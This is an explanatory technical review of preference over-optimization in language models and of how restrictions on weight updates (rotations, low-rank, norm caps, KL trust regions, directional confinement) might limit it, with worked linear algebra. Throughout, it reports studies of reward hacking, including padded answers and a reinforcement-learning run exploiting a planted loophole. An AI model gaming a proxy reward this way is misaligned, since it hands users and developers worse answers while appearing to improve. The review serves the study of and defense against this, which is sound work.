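# Geometric restrictions on weight updates as a defense against preference over-optimization

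## Preference over-optimization and the ways to restrict a weight update

Preference over-optimization occurs when training keeps raising a language model's score on some measure of what people like, but past a certain point the model's answers get worse. One proposed defense leaves the measure unchanged and restricts how training can change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes.

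*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of over-optimization, using several models' answers to the question "What should i call you?" OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its name as Assistant and offered to help, in two short sentences. A model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training on human preferences, also gave the name Assistant. It then discussed what to call it in formal contexts, denied having emotions, thanked the user for the question, signed off as if ending a letter, suggested two more names in parentheses and ended with many blank lines.

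The averages show the same pattern as that single reply. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, DPO raised the mean answer length of a Mistral-7B model from 790 to 1,347, an increase of 70 percent. Length alone doesn't prove over-optimization. After a correction for length, the model's answers beat GPT-4's 9.7 percent of the time, up from 2.5 percent before DPO, so training improved the model on balance, though it also made it wordier.

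### From preference pairs to DPO

Preference training usually starts from a model, called the reference model, that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. It writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model marks the better one. Each record in the resulting dataset holds a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

The older route trains a second network on these pairs, the reward model, which gives any answer a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

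$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards mean even odds, a difference of 1 means 73 percent, and a difference of 2 means 88 percent. Once the reward model fits the recorded choices, reinforcement learning takes over: the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most versions subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that the trained model $\pi$ maximizes

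$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), the standard measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved. It is the average of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over answers that the trained model writes. Suppose the reference model gives a short answer half the time and a long one half the time, and the trained model gives the long one 90 percent of the time. The divergence is then $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, about 0.37. It would be zero if nothing had changed. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the divergence.

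Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The penalized objective has a known best solution, in which the model multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

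where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula leaves a loss that contains only the language model and its reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

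Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and gives more weight to pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios, so halving the probability of the rejected answer lowers the loss as much as doubling that of the preferred answer. But the preferred answer's probability can't rise above 1, while the rejected answer's log probability can fall without limit. Yang and colleagues attribute the rambling to this asymmetry. In their measurements on held-out pairs, DPO widened the gap mainly by making rejected answers less likely, which also suppressed whatever was good in them.

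### Proxy reward, true reward and the hump

All of these methods optimize a stand-in for what developers want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) calls any such stand-in a proxy reward, whether it is a trained reward model, a rule that checks the final answer or a language model acting as judge. DPO's proxy is the implicit reward $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which its loss fits to the recorded preferences. The true reward is the quality developers actually want. Nobody can compute it directly, so experimenters estimate it with a stronger reward model, human raters or a check that lacks the proxy's loophole.

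An exploit is a behavior that the proxy reward scores higher than the true reward does. Padding is the classic example. If raters somewhat preferred longer answers, a reward model may give credit for length itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) calls the difference between the two rewards the proxy gap and describes reward hacking as training that shifts probability towards outputs in that gap. Over-optimization is the stage when further training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

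Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard demonstration of over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They had this "gold" model label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and then trained a language model against one of the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, flattened and then fell. The paper also fits a formula to the gold score's curve.

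Later work found the same rise and fall in gold score in other settings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with rewards from written grading rubrics and tested it on a harder benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72 percent. DPO shows the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained summarization models with DPO and two related losses, and the runs with the weakest KL constraint peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

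The hump is common but not guaranteed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the answers are still ranked correctly, so picking answers by that proxy does no systematic harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favor behaviors that training can amplify.

Sometimes true performance falls without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal reasoning model early in a training run. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33, or 14 fewer correct answers. The logged KL divergence never reached 0.01. By comparison, Gao and colleagues put the divergence from drawing 1,000 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one at about 6. The two figures may not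 be comparable (if the log holds an average per token, the drift over a whole answer is larger), and 84 questions is a small sample. Still, the run is a reason not to assume that a small divergence is safe.

### What a weight matrix does

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. A matrix $W$ takes a list of numbers $x$, the input vector, and returns another list, $y = Wx$. Each row belongs to one neuron, which multiplies the inputs by its own weights and adds up the results. A matrix of two neurons is enough to show the geometry:

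$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $W$ maps $(1,0)$ to $(3,0)$, which is three times as long, and leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged. It stretches inputs between these two directions by a factor between 1 and 3. For example, $(1,1)$ becomes $(3,1)$, which is about 2.2 times as long. The factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of $W$, and the corresponding input and output directions are its singular directions. Every matrix has singular values and singular directions, though the directions rarely line up with the axes as they do here.

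The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, here two. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 3, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, $\sqrt{9+1} \approx 3.16$, which equals the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The two norms can differ greatly. A matrix with a hundred singular values of 0.1 has a spectral norm of only 0.1 but a Frobenius norm of 1, because the Frobenius norm combines the small stretches in all hundred directions.

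The weight update $\Delta W$ is the matrix after training minus the matrix before, and it has a rank and norms of its own. If training changes the upper right entry of $W$ from 0 to 0.5, the update has rank one, and both its norms are 0.5. It acts only on the second input coordinate, half of which it adds to the first output. Thinking Machines' *Modular Manifolds*, an AI company's essay on constraining weight matrices, gives the inequality that makes the spectral norm useful here:

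$$\|(W + \Delta W)x - Wx\| \le \|\Delta W\|_{\text{spectral}} \cdot \|x\|$$

Whatever the input, the layer's output moves by at most the spectral norm of the update times the input's length.

### Five restrictions

Researchers have tried five main ways of restricting the change, several of which began as answers to other problems.

- Orthogonal updates multiply the pretrained matrix by a rotation or reflection. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* (2023) proposed them for image generators, in order to keep the angle between every pair of neurons in a layer. That also fixes the layer's hyperspherical energy, a number that rises as the neurons' weight vectors point in more similar directions.
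- Low-rank updates write $\Delta W$ as the product of two thin matrices, so that it can act in only a few directions. *LoRA* (2021) introduced them to save money: on GPT-3 they cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.
- Norm-bounded updates may not exceed a set size in a stated norm. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) puts a ceiling on each singular value of a low-rank update, which caps the spectral and Frobenius norms together.
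- A trust region is the set of models within a set distance of some reference point, usually in KL divergence. The point need not be the original model. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in Gao's experiments, discourages large moves away from a recent version of the model, and many short moves can still add up to a long one.
- Confinement to chosen directions decides in advance where the update may point. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, run a few training steps on clean data, take the main output directions of the resulting update and project all later gradients onto them.

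A trust region in KL divergence limits the outputs directly, while the other four restrictions limit the weights, and how tightly that constrains the outputs is uncertain. The inequality above covers a single layer, but a language model has dozens, with nonlinear steps between them. A restriction may also permit a very large update. Rotating both neurons of the small matrix by 90 degrees preserves their lengths, the angle between them and both singular values, yet the update has a spectral norm of about 4.2, larger than that of $W$. Conversely, a large update may have no effect on the outputs. If no input used the second coordinate, training could rewrite the whole second column without changing any output.

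Research on forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, offers some evidence on which kind of drift matters. *RL's Razor* (2025) concluded that forgetting depends on the KL divergence from the base model on the new task, not on the choice of training algorithm. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) checked this across its own models, methods and datasets and found a correlation of only 0.52, with less forgetting at some larger divergences. Output drift therefore seems to predict forgetting, but far from completely. Neither result is about exploits, which can appear in a model that has forgotten nothing.

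### A moved frontier or a later arrival

A restriction can help by reducing exploitation or by only delaying it. To tell which, one can plot the frontier, which is the best true reward that a method reaches at each level of KL divergence or proxy reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) estimates the reward-KL frontier for a given reward function from about a thousand samples of the base model per prompt. A restriction reduces exploitation if it moves the frontier, so that the true reward is higher at the same KL divergence or proxy reward. It only delays exploitation if the model follows the same curve more slowly.

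A plot of true reward against training steps can't show whether a restriction prevents over-optimization or only delays it. Suppose the true reward of an unrestricted run peaks at step 100 and collapses by step 200. A restriction that only halves how fast the model changes would move the peak to step 200 and the collapse to step 400. If both runs stop at step 200, the unrestricted model has collapsed and the restricted one is at its best, even though their curves would coincide if plotted against KL divergence. A lower learning rate would have the same effect, and stopping the unrestricted run at step 100 would give an equally good model in half the steps.

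When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had drifted. The penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve. They compare this effect to early stopping and caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. The results of Deng and colleagues are harder to interpret. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited a planted loophole to reach a proxy reward near 0.9 within about 50 steps, while their most restricted run had not reached that level after 400. They describe the effect as a delay, but they plot both rewards against steps, where a shifted frontier could look much the same.

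KL divergence is itself an imperfect measure. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model increase it without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. They advise against using it to compare different optimization methods, and a restricted update is arguably a different method. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score is better for judging exploitation, because it shows how much real quality came with each gain in proxy score. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. In Gao's runs, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so the gold score at a given proxy score was slightly lower. Plotting against the proxy score also shows nothing about scores that the restricted run never reaches.

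An intervention can also shift the frontier without preventing over-optimization. In experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, adding a length correction to DPO changed the curve of win rate against KL divergence. The corrected model did worse at low divergence than the model trained with ordinary DPO, and it still over-optimized.

If a paper only plots true reward against training steps, the height of the peak is still informative. Moving more slowly along a curve can't raise its highest point, so if a restricted run's true reward exceeds the unrestricted run's best by more than the noise between repeated runs, the restricted run must be on a different curve.

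## What each restriction guarantees about the weights

Only experiments can show whether a restriction moves the frontier. What it guarantees about the weights follows from linear algebra, and the earlier two-neuron matrix, with singular values 3 and 1, is enough to check most of it by hand:

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Papers on orthogonal fine-tuning usually write each neuron as a column of $W$ instead of a row, so the layer computes $W^\top x$. The formulas below follow that convention. $W_0$ is the same matrix under either convention, and its neurons $w_1 = (3,0)$ and $w_2 = (0,1)$ are at right angles.

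### Rotations keep lengths and angles

A matrix $R$ is orthogonal if $R^\top R = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. An orthogonal update replaces $W_0$ with $RW_0$, so it applies the same rotation or reflection to every neuron in the layer. The proof of what survives takes one line:

$$(RW_0)^\top (RW_0) = W_0^\top R^\top R\, W_0 = W_0^\top W_0$$

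The Gram matrix $W^\top W$ holds the dot product of every pair of neurons. Its diagonal entries are the neurons' squared lengths, and dividing any other entry by the lengths of its two neurons gives the cosine of the angle between them. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $W$. An orthogonal update doesn't change the Gram matrix, so it preserves all lengths, angles and singular values, whichever $R$ training arrives at. $W_0$ and every rotated version of it have the Gram matrix $\text{diag}(9, 1)$.

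Hyperspherical energy depends only on the angles. If $\hat{w}_i$ is neuron $i$ scaled to length one, the energy of the layer is

$$\text{HE}(W) = \sum_{i \neq j} \|\hat{w}_i - \hat{w}_j\|^{-1}$$

The two unit neurons of $W_0$ are $\sqrt{2}$ apart and the sum counts the pair twice, so the energy is $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If the neurons were 10 degrees apart, the energy would be 11.5. The energy is a much cruder summary than the Gram matrix because it ignores the neurons' lengths. Also, in a layer with thousands of neurons, very different arrangements can have the same energy.

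The case for protecting the angles among neurons is partly conjecture. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* supports it with a small network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of flowers. The network could rebuild a picture almost perfectly from the angles between its neurons and their inputs, while the magnitudes alone were useless. But rotating the neurons changes their angles to the inputs. The paper further hypothesizes that the angles among the neurons hold the model's knowledge.

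Written out in full, the earlier 90-degree rotation shows how much the guarantee leaves open:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad RW_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad RW_0 - W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & -1 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The update has a Frobenius norm of $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$, compared with 3.16 for $W_0$. The input $(1,0)$ produced $(3,0)$ before the update and produces $(0,-1)$ after it. Turning the neurons by 180 degrees gives $-W_0$, which flips the sign of every output but leaves the lengths, angles, singular values and energy unchanged.

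The new layer computes $(RW_0)^\top x = W_0^\top (R^\top x)$, which is the old layer applied to a rotated input. It can still produce the same output patterns at the same strengths, but different inputs trigger them. $R$ rotates the input singular directions and leaves the output singular directions unchanged.

Orthogonality limits the size of an update only loosely. $R$ can at most reverse a vector, so the update's spectral norm can't exceed 6, twice that of $W_0$. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* also proposes a constrained variant that requires $\|R - I\| \le \epsilon$. If the norm is the spectral norm and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the neurons of $W_0$ can turn by at most 5.7 degrees and the update's spectral norm is at most 0.3.

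Gradient descent on the entries of $R$ would soon make it stop being orthogonal. The usual remedy is the Cayley map, which builds $R$ from a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top = -Q$:

$$R = (I + Q)(I - Q)^{-1}$$

The two factors commute, so $R^\top R = I$ for every such $Q$. Training can then adjust the entries of $Q$ freely, starting from $Q = 0$, where $R = I$ and the weights are the pretrained ones. In two dimensions, $Q$ has one free number, $q$, and $R$ is a rotation by $2\arctan q$, so $q = 1$ gives the 90-degree turn above. The map can't produce reflections, and it only approaches a 180-degree turn as $q$ grows without limit.

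### Which methods are exactly orthogonal

Many fine-tuning methods multiply the pretrained matrix by something, and small differences in the multiplication change what survives. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, classify 382 methods and match the basic kinds of multiplication with their complete invariants. A complete invariant is a quantity that two matrices share exactly when an allowed multiplication turns one into the other. In the column convention, they are:

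- For $RW_0$, which rotates or reflects the neurons, the invariant is the Gram matrix $W^\top W$.
- For $W_0P$, with an orthogonal $P$ that mixes the outputs, it is $WW^\top$. This also fixes the singular values, but not the neurons' lengths or angles.
- For $RW_0P$, with both at once, only the singular values remain.
- Multiplying each neuron by its own positive number preserves the neurons' directions.
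- Multiplying each entry by its own nonzero number preserves only the positions of the zeros.

Completeness also limits the defense, because a rotation or reflection can turn $W_0$ into any matrix with the same Gram matrix. An orthogonal update is therefore guaranteed to preserve only the Gram matrix and the properties that follow from it.

The first two kinds are easy to confuse. If $P$ is a rotation by 45 degrees, the singular values of $W_0P$ are still 3 and 1, but both neurons now have length 2.24, the angle between them is 143 degrees, and the hyperspherical energy falls from 1.41 to 1.05. In *HOFT*, Moreno Arcas, Sanchis and colleagues (2025) propose rotating on both sides and describe the result as preserving hyperspherical energy. They treat unchanged energy as the same thing as unchanged singular values, but this example shows that the energy can change while the singular values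 stay the same.

Software adds further differences. The original Cayley construction is exactly orthogonal, up to rounding. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable*, replace its matrix inverse, which is slow and numerically unstable for large matrices, with the first few terms of a series. They report that approximate orthogonality performs quite well in practice. A five-term version of this shortcut has been the default for orthogonal fine-tuning in Hugging Face's PEFT, a widely used software library, since version 0.18. Li and colleagues calculate that it gives

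$$R^\top R = (I - Q^4)^2$$

With $q = 0.1$, the shortened series shrinks both neurons of $W_0$ by 0.01 percent, and with $q = 0.5$ it shrinks them by 6 percent. With $q = 1$, where the exact map turns the neurons by 90 degrees, the series returns the zero matrix, which erases the layer. $Q$ usually stays much closer to zero than that, so a single round of fine-tuning does little damage. But the errors compound if developers repeatedly merge the update into the weights and fine-tune again. In a simulation by Li and colleagues with small values of $Q$, the Gram matrix had shrunk by 0.2 percent after one merge and 22 percent after 200. In larger matrices, the series shrinks some directions more than others, which also changes the angles.

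Other versions add a trainable scale. *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning* proposes an extension that gives each neuron a positive scale. If training shrank the first neuron of $W_0$ tenfold and enlarged the second tenfold, the hyperspherical energy would still be 1.41, but the singular values would be 10 and 0.3. PEFT's implementation of BOFT, a variant that composes rotations from sparse factors, has such a scale and lets it become negative, which can also reverse angles. The official code of GOFT, which uses rotations in coordinate planes, scales the inputs by default and so preserves neither lengths nor angles. PEFT's own orthogonal method rotated the output side up to version 0.13. Two experiments that both report orthogonal fine-tuning may therefore have had different guarantees, depending on the software version and settings.

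Even the exact guarantee only concerns which weights training can reach. Li and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that models retain knowledge because the geometry is preserved. They point to a control experiment with ETHER, a reflection-based method, in which a non-orthogonal variant was about as stable.

### Low-rank updates leave some inputs alone

In the column convention, LoRA's two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ give

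$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r} A^\top B, \qquad \Delta W^\top x = \frac{\alpha}{r} B^\top (Ax)$$

$A$ and $B$ have $r$ rows each, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The second formula gives the change in the layer's output, which depends on the input $x$ only through $Ax$, the dot products of $x$ with the $r$ rows of $A$. If $x$ is orthogonal to all those rows, $Ax$ is zero and the layer's output is exactly what it was before training. When $x$ has 4,096 entries and the rank is 8, such inputs form a space of at least 4,088 dimensions.

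That sounds like strong protection, but the training run itself chooses the rows of $A$, and real inputs are rarely exactly orthogonal to them. The rank also puts no limit on the size of the update. The following update has rank one for every nonzero $t$:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ t & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = W_0 + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ t & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(1,0)$ still gives $(3,0)$ for any $t$. The input $(0,1)$ used to give $(0,1)$ and now gives $(t,1)$. If $t$ is 100, the angle between the neurons drops from 90 to 1.7 degrees, the energy rises from 1.41 to about 67, and the singular values become roughly 100 and 0.03. Li and colleagues call the set of updates LoRA can reach a cone, meaning that if training can reach an update, it can also reach any multiple of it.

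The rank does limit how many directions can grow this much, since at most $r$ of the new singular values can exceed the largest old one. But this limit weakens if developers merge the update and begin a new one. Li and colleagues show that $K$ rounds of merging can produce a combined update of rank $Kr$, so 512 rounds at rank 8 may produce a full-rank update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Exactly orthogonal updates keep their guarantee after merging, because a product of rotations is still a rotation.

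Orthogonal inputs are protected one layer at a time, so a prompt can lose this protection when training changes several layers. Suppose that, before training, a prompt reached this layer as the vector $(1,0)$, which the update above doesn't affect. If training also changes an earlier layer, the same prompt might arrive as $(1, 0.1)$, which the update does affect. With $t = 100$, the output is then $(13, 0.1)$ instead of $(3,0)$.

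Some methods combine the two guarantees. A Householder reflection $I - 2uu^\top/\|u\|^2$ reverses the direction $u$ and leaves everything orthogonal to it in place, so multiplying $W_0$ by $r$ reflections is an orthogonal update of rank at most $r$. Taking $u = (0,1)$ turns $W_0$ into $\text{diag}(3,-1)$. The Gram matrix stays the same, the input $(1,0)$ still gives $(3,0)$, and the update has rank one and a spectral norm of 2.

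Confining updates to chosen directions gives a firmer guarantee than limiting their rank, because the directions are known before training starts. Deng and colleagues restrict the output side. If only the first output of $W_0$ may change, the first neuron can change without limit, but the second stays at $(0,1)$ and its output for any input is the same as before training. This guarantee holds only if the optimizer's steps stay inside the allowed space. Plain gradient descent stays inside if its gradients are projected, but Adam, the most common optimizer, rescales each entry separately and can step outside unless the training code also projects its steps.

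### A cap on size keeps the singular values close

A norm bound limits the size of an update, which a low-rank restriction does not. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* builds the cap into the formula for the update, which in the column convention is $\Delta W = 2A^\top S B$. The diagonal matrix $S$ holds the caps, and a version of the Cayley map ensures that $AA^\top + BB^\top = I$. At rank one, for example, $A$ and $B$ are vectors whose squared lengths add up to one, so twice the product of their lengths is at most one, and the update's norm is at most the single number in $S$. The paper proves that the formula can produce every matrix within the caps.

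Two classical results turn the size of an update into limits on how much the pretrained structure can change. Weyl's inequality covers the singular values. If $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th largest, then

$$|\sigma_k(W) - \sigma_k(W_0)| \le \|\Delta W\|_{\text{spectral}}$$

An update with a spectral norm of 0.1 therefore leaves the first singular value of $W_0$ between 2.9 and 3.1 and the second between 0.9 and 1.1. The update produced by the 90-degree rotation has a spectral norm of 4.24 but changes neither singular value, so an unchanged spectrum after training doesn't prove that the weights barely moved.

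Wedin's theorem, from 1972, covers the singular directions. Cai and Zhang (2016), in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics*, state it with a gap between a new singular value and an old one. For the $k$ leading directions on either side, with $\theta$ the largest angle between the old and new sets, it implies

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_{\text{spectral}}}{\delta}, \qquad \delta = \sigma_k(W) - \sigma_{k+1}(W_0) > 0$$

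By Weyl's inequality, the first singular value of the new matrix is at least 2.9 after an update of size 0.1. The second singular value of $W_0$ is 1, so the gap is at least 1.9. Therefore $\sin\theta$ is at most $0.1/1.9 \approx 0.053$, and the leading directions turn by no more than 3.0 degrees. This limit is nearly tight, since adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries of $W_0$ turns these directions by 2.9 degrees.

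Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, a study of how reinforcement learning changes weights, print the theorem with a different gap. They use $\sigma_k(W_0) - \sigma_{k+1}(W_0)$, which involves only the pretrained matrix. That is more convenient, because it is known before training, but the inequality is then false. The update $\text{diag}(-1.1, 1.1)$ is a counterexample:

$$W_0 + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

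The update has a spectral norm of 1.1 and the gap in $W_0$ is 2, so the printed version limits $\sin\theta$ to 0.55, which is an angle of 33 degrees. The actual turn is 90 degrees, because the second axis has overtaken the first as the leading direction. With the correct gap, $2.1 - 1 = 1.1$, the theorem gives $\sin\theta \le 1$, which holds for any angle.

A bound can use only the pretrained gap if it also accounts for the size of the update. For a closely related measure of distance, *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) subtracts the update's norm from the gap and multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{2}$. For an update of norm 0.1 to $W_0$, this gives $\sqrt{2} \cdot 0.1 / 1.9 \approx 0.07$. The error in *The Path Not Taken* matters little when updates are much smaller than the gap. The paper also measures the rotation of trained models directly, and those measurements don't depend on the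 theorem.

Narrow gaps between singular values are a more practical difficulty. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) notes that Wedin-type bounds become loose or even vacuous unless the gap is comparable to the size of the perturbation. A large weight matrix has thousands of singular values, and neighboring ones are often close together. If two of them were 1.05 and 1.00, an update with a spectral norm of 0.05 could swap the order of their singular directions. This might not matter much for behavior, because the layer's outputs would move by at most 0.05 times the length of the input. Large rotations among singular directions with nearly equal singular values are therefore weak evidence of a large change in what the layer does.

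These bounds all apply to the total update, but many training methods limit each step instead, and the limits add up. If every step has a spectral norm of at most 0.01, the total can reach 10 after 1,000 steps, more than three times the largest singular value of $W_0$. It reaches 10 only if all the steps point the same way. If the steps were at right angles to one another and each had a Frobenius norm of 0.01, the total Frobenius norm would be about 0.32. But optimization against a fixed proxy reward tends to move the weights repeatedly in similar directions, so it isn't safe to assume the total will stay that small. To guarantee a total of at most 0.1 over 1,000 steps, each step would have to be limited to 0.0001.

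Small rotations add up in the same way, and 1,000 turns of 0.09 degrees make a 90-degree rotation. The Gram matrix stays the same throughout because each rotation preserves it exactly, so no error accumulates. A cap on total change can rule out particular sets of weights however long the run is, which a limit on step size can't do.

### Trust regions limit the outputs, and the weights only sometimes

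A trust region in KL divergence works in the opposite direction, by limiting the outputs and thereby, under some conditions, the weights. Let $\theta$ now stand for all the weights of the model and $\Delta$ for the change in them. Probabilities must always add up to one, so the first-order changes in their logarithms cancel on average. The KL divergence therefore starts with a quadratic term:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta+\Delta} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^\top F\, \Delta + O(\|\Delta\|^3)$$

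$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the log probabilities of the model's answers respond to each change in the weights. The accuracy of the approximation can be checked on a model with a single weight $\theta$. This model gives a long answer with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, and otherwise a short one. At $\theta = 0$, both answers are equally likely and $F$ is 0.25. Moving the weight to 0.2 raises the probability of a long answer to 55 percent. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.005, and the exact value is 0.00498.

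If the curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction in which the update moves, the quadratic term is at least $\mu\|\Delta\|^2/2$. A KL limit of $K$ then gives

$$\|\Delta\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

Zhu and colleagues prove this for small enough $K$, up to a correction that vanishes as $K$ shrinks. The norm is taken over all the weights together, so the Frobenius norm of the change in any single matrix is within the same limit.

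How far the weights can move under a KL limit of $K$ depends strongly on $\mu$. With $K = 0.01$ and $\mu = 1$, they can move by at most 0.14. For $W_0$, this keeps each singular value within 0.14 of its old value and, by the correct form of Wedin's theorem, the leading directions within 4.4 degrees. With the same $K$ and $\mu = 0.0001$, the weights can move by up to 14, nearly five times the largest singular value of $W_0$. The quadratic approximation probably doesn't hold for a movement that large, so the figure is best read as a sign that the KL limit no longer constrains the weights.

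Nobody has a reliable value of $\mu$ for a large language model. Zhu and colleagues call measuring the curvature directly "computationally prohibitive" for reasoning models with long outputs, and use a substitute based on the largest entries of a low-rank approximation to each matrix. In some directions $\mu$ is exactly zero. They prove that applying matching rotations to two matrices in an attention layer, which moves information between words, leaves the layer's output unchanged. More simply, if two consecutive layers have no nonlinear step between them, reversing the sign of every weight in both leaves the final output unchanged. If one of those layers is $W_0$, it has moved by a spectral norm of 6 at a KL divergence of zero.

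For preference training, the limit on the outputs may be more useful than the limit on the weights. By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence on a given prompt is $K$, the probability of any behavior on that prompt can rise by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. For $K = 0.01$, that is about 7 percentage points. If the limit applies only to the average over prompts, the probability can rise by more on some of them.

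Even when each step is limited, total KL divergence can grow faster than total distance. If the curvature stays roughly constant and 1,000 steps all point the same way, the distance grows by a factor of 1,000 and the KL divergence by a factor of a million. Steps with a divergence of 0.000001 each could therefore add up to 1. The bound that Zhu and colleagues prove covers only a single step. When they ran DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that restrains individual steps, without a penalty for total drift, the KL divergence rose steadily over the run.

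### What the guarantees have in common

These theorems limit how far or in what way the weights can change. None of them depends on the reward, so the limits apply equally to all changes, whether they exploit the proxy or improve the answers.

Suppose the first output of $W_0$ controls how much the model pads its answers, and the proxy reward would rise if that output were larger on the input $(0,1)$, where it is now 0. An orthogonal update could raise it to 3 by turning the first neuron to $(0,3)$. A low-rank update could raise it to any value. A spectral norm cap of 0.1 would stop it at 0.1. Confining the update to the second output would keep the first at 0, but confining it to the first would set no limit. Under a KL limit, the maximum would depend on how strongly padding affects the probabilities of the model's answers. These limits would all be the same if the first output controlled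 something useful, such as checking a calculation.

A restriction can therefore rule out an exploit only if the exploit requires a change that the restriction forbids, and it helps overall only if useful behavior doesn't require the same change. Whether both conditions hold depends on the model, the data and the proxy reward. The table compares the guarantees for a single layer, except for the trust region row, which covers the whole model.

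| Restriction | Exactly preserved | Preserved within a limit | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rotation or reflection of the neurons | Neuron lengths and angles, hyperspherical energy, singular values, output directions | Size of the update, at most twice the spectral norm of $W_0$ | Input directions |
| Rotation by a shortened Cayley series | Nothing | Gram matrix and singular values, closely while $Q$ is small | Input directions |
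| Rotation with a positive scale per neuron | Angles, hyperspherical energy | Nothing | Neuron lengths, singular values, singular directions |
| Low rank | Outputs for inputs orthogonal to the rows of $A$ | Number of singular values above the old maximum, at most $r$ | Size of the update, choice of input directions, neuron angles |
| Norm cap on the total update | Nothing | Outputs, singular values, and singular directions where gaps are wide | Direction of the update |
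| KL trust region around the reference model | Nothing | Output probabilities, and the weights where curvature is high | Weight changes that barely affect the outputs |
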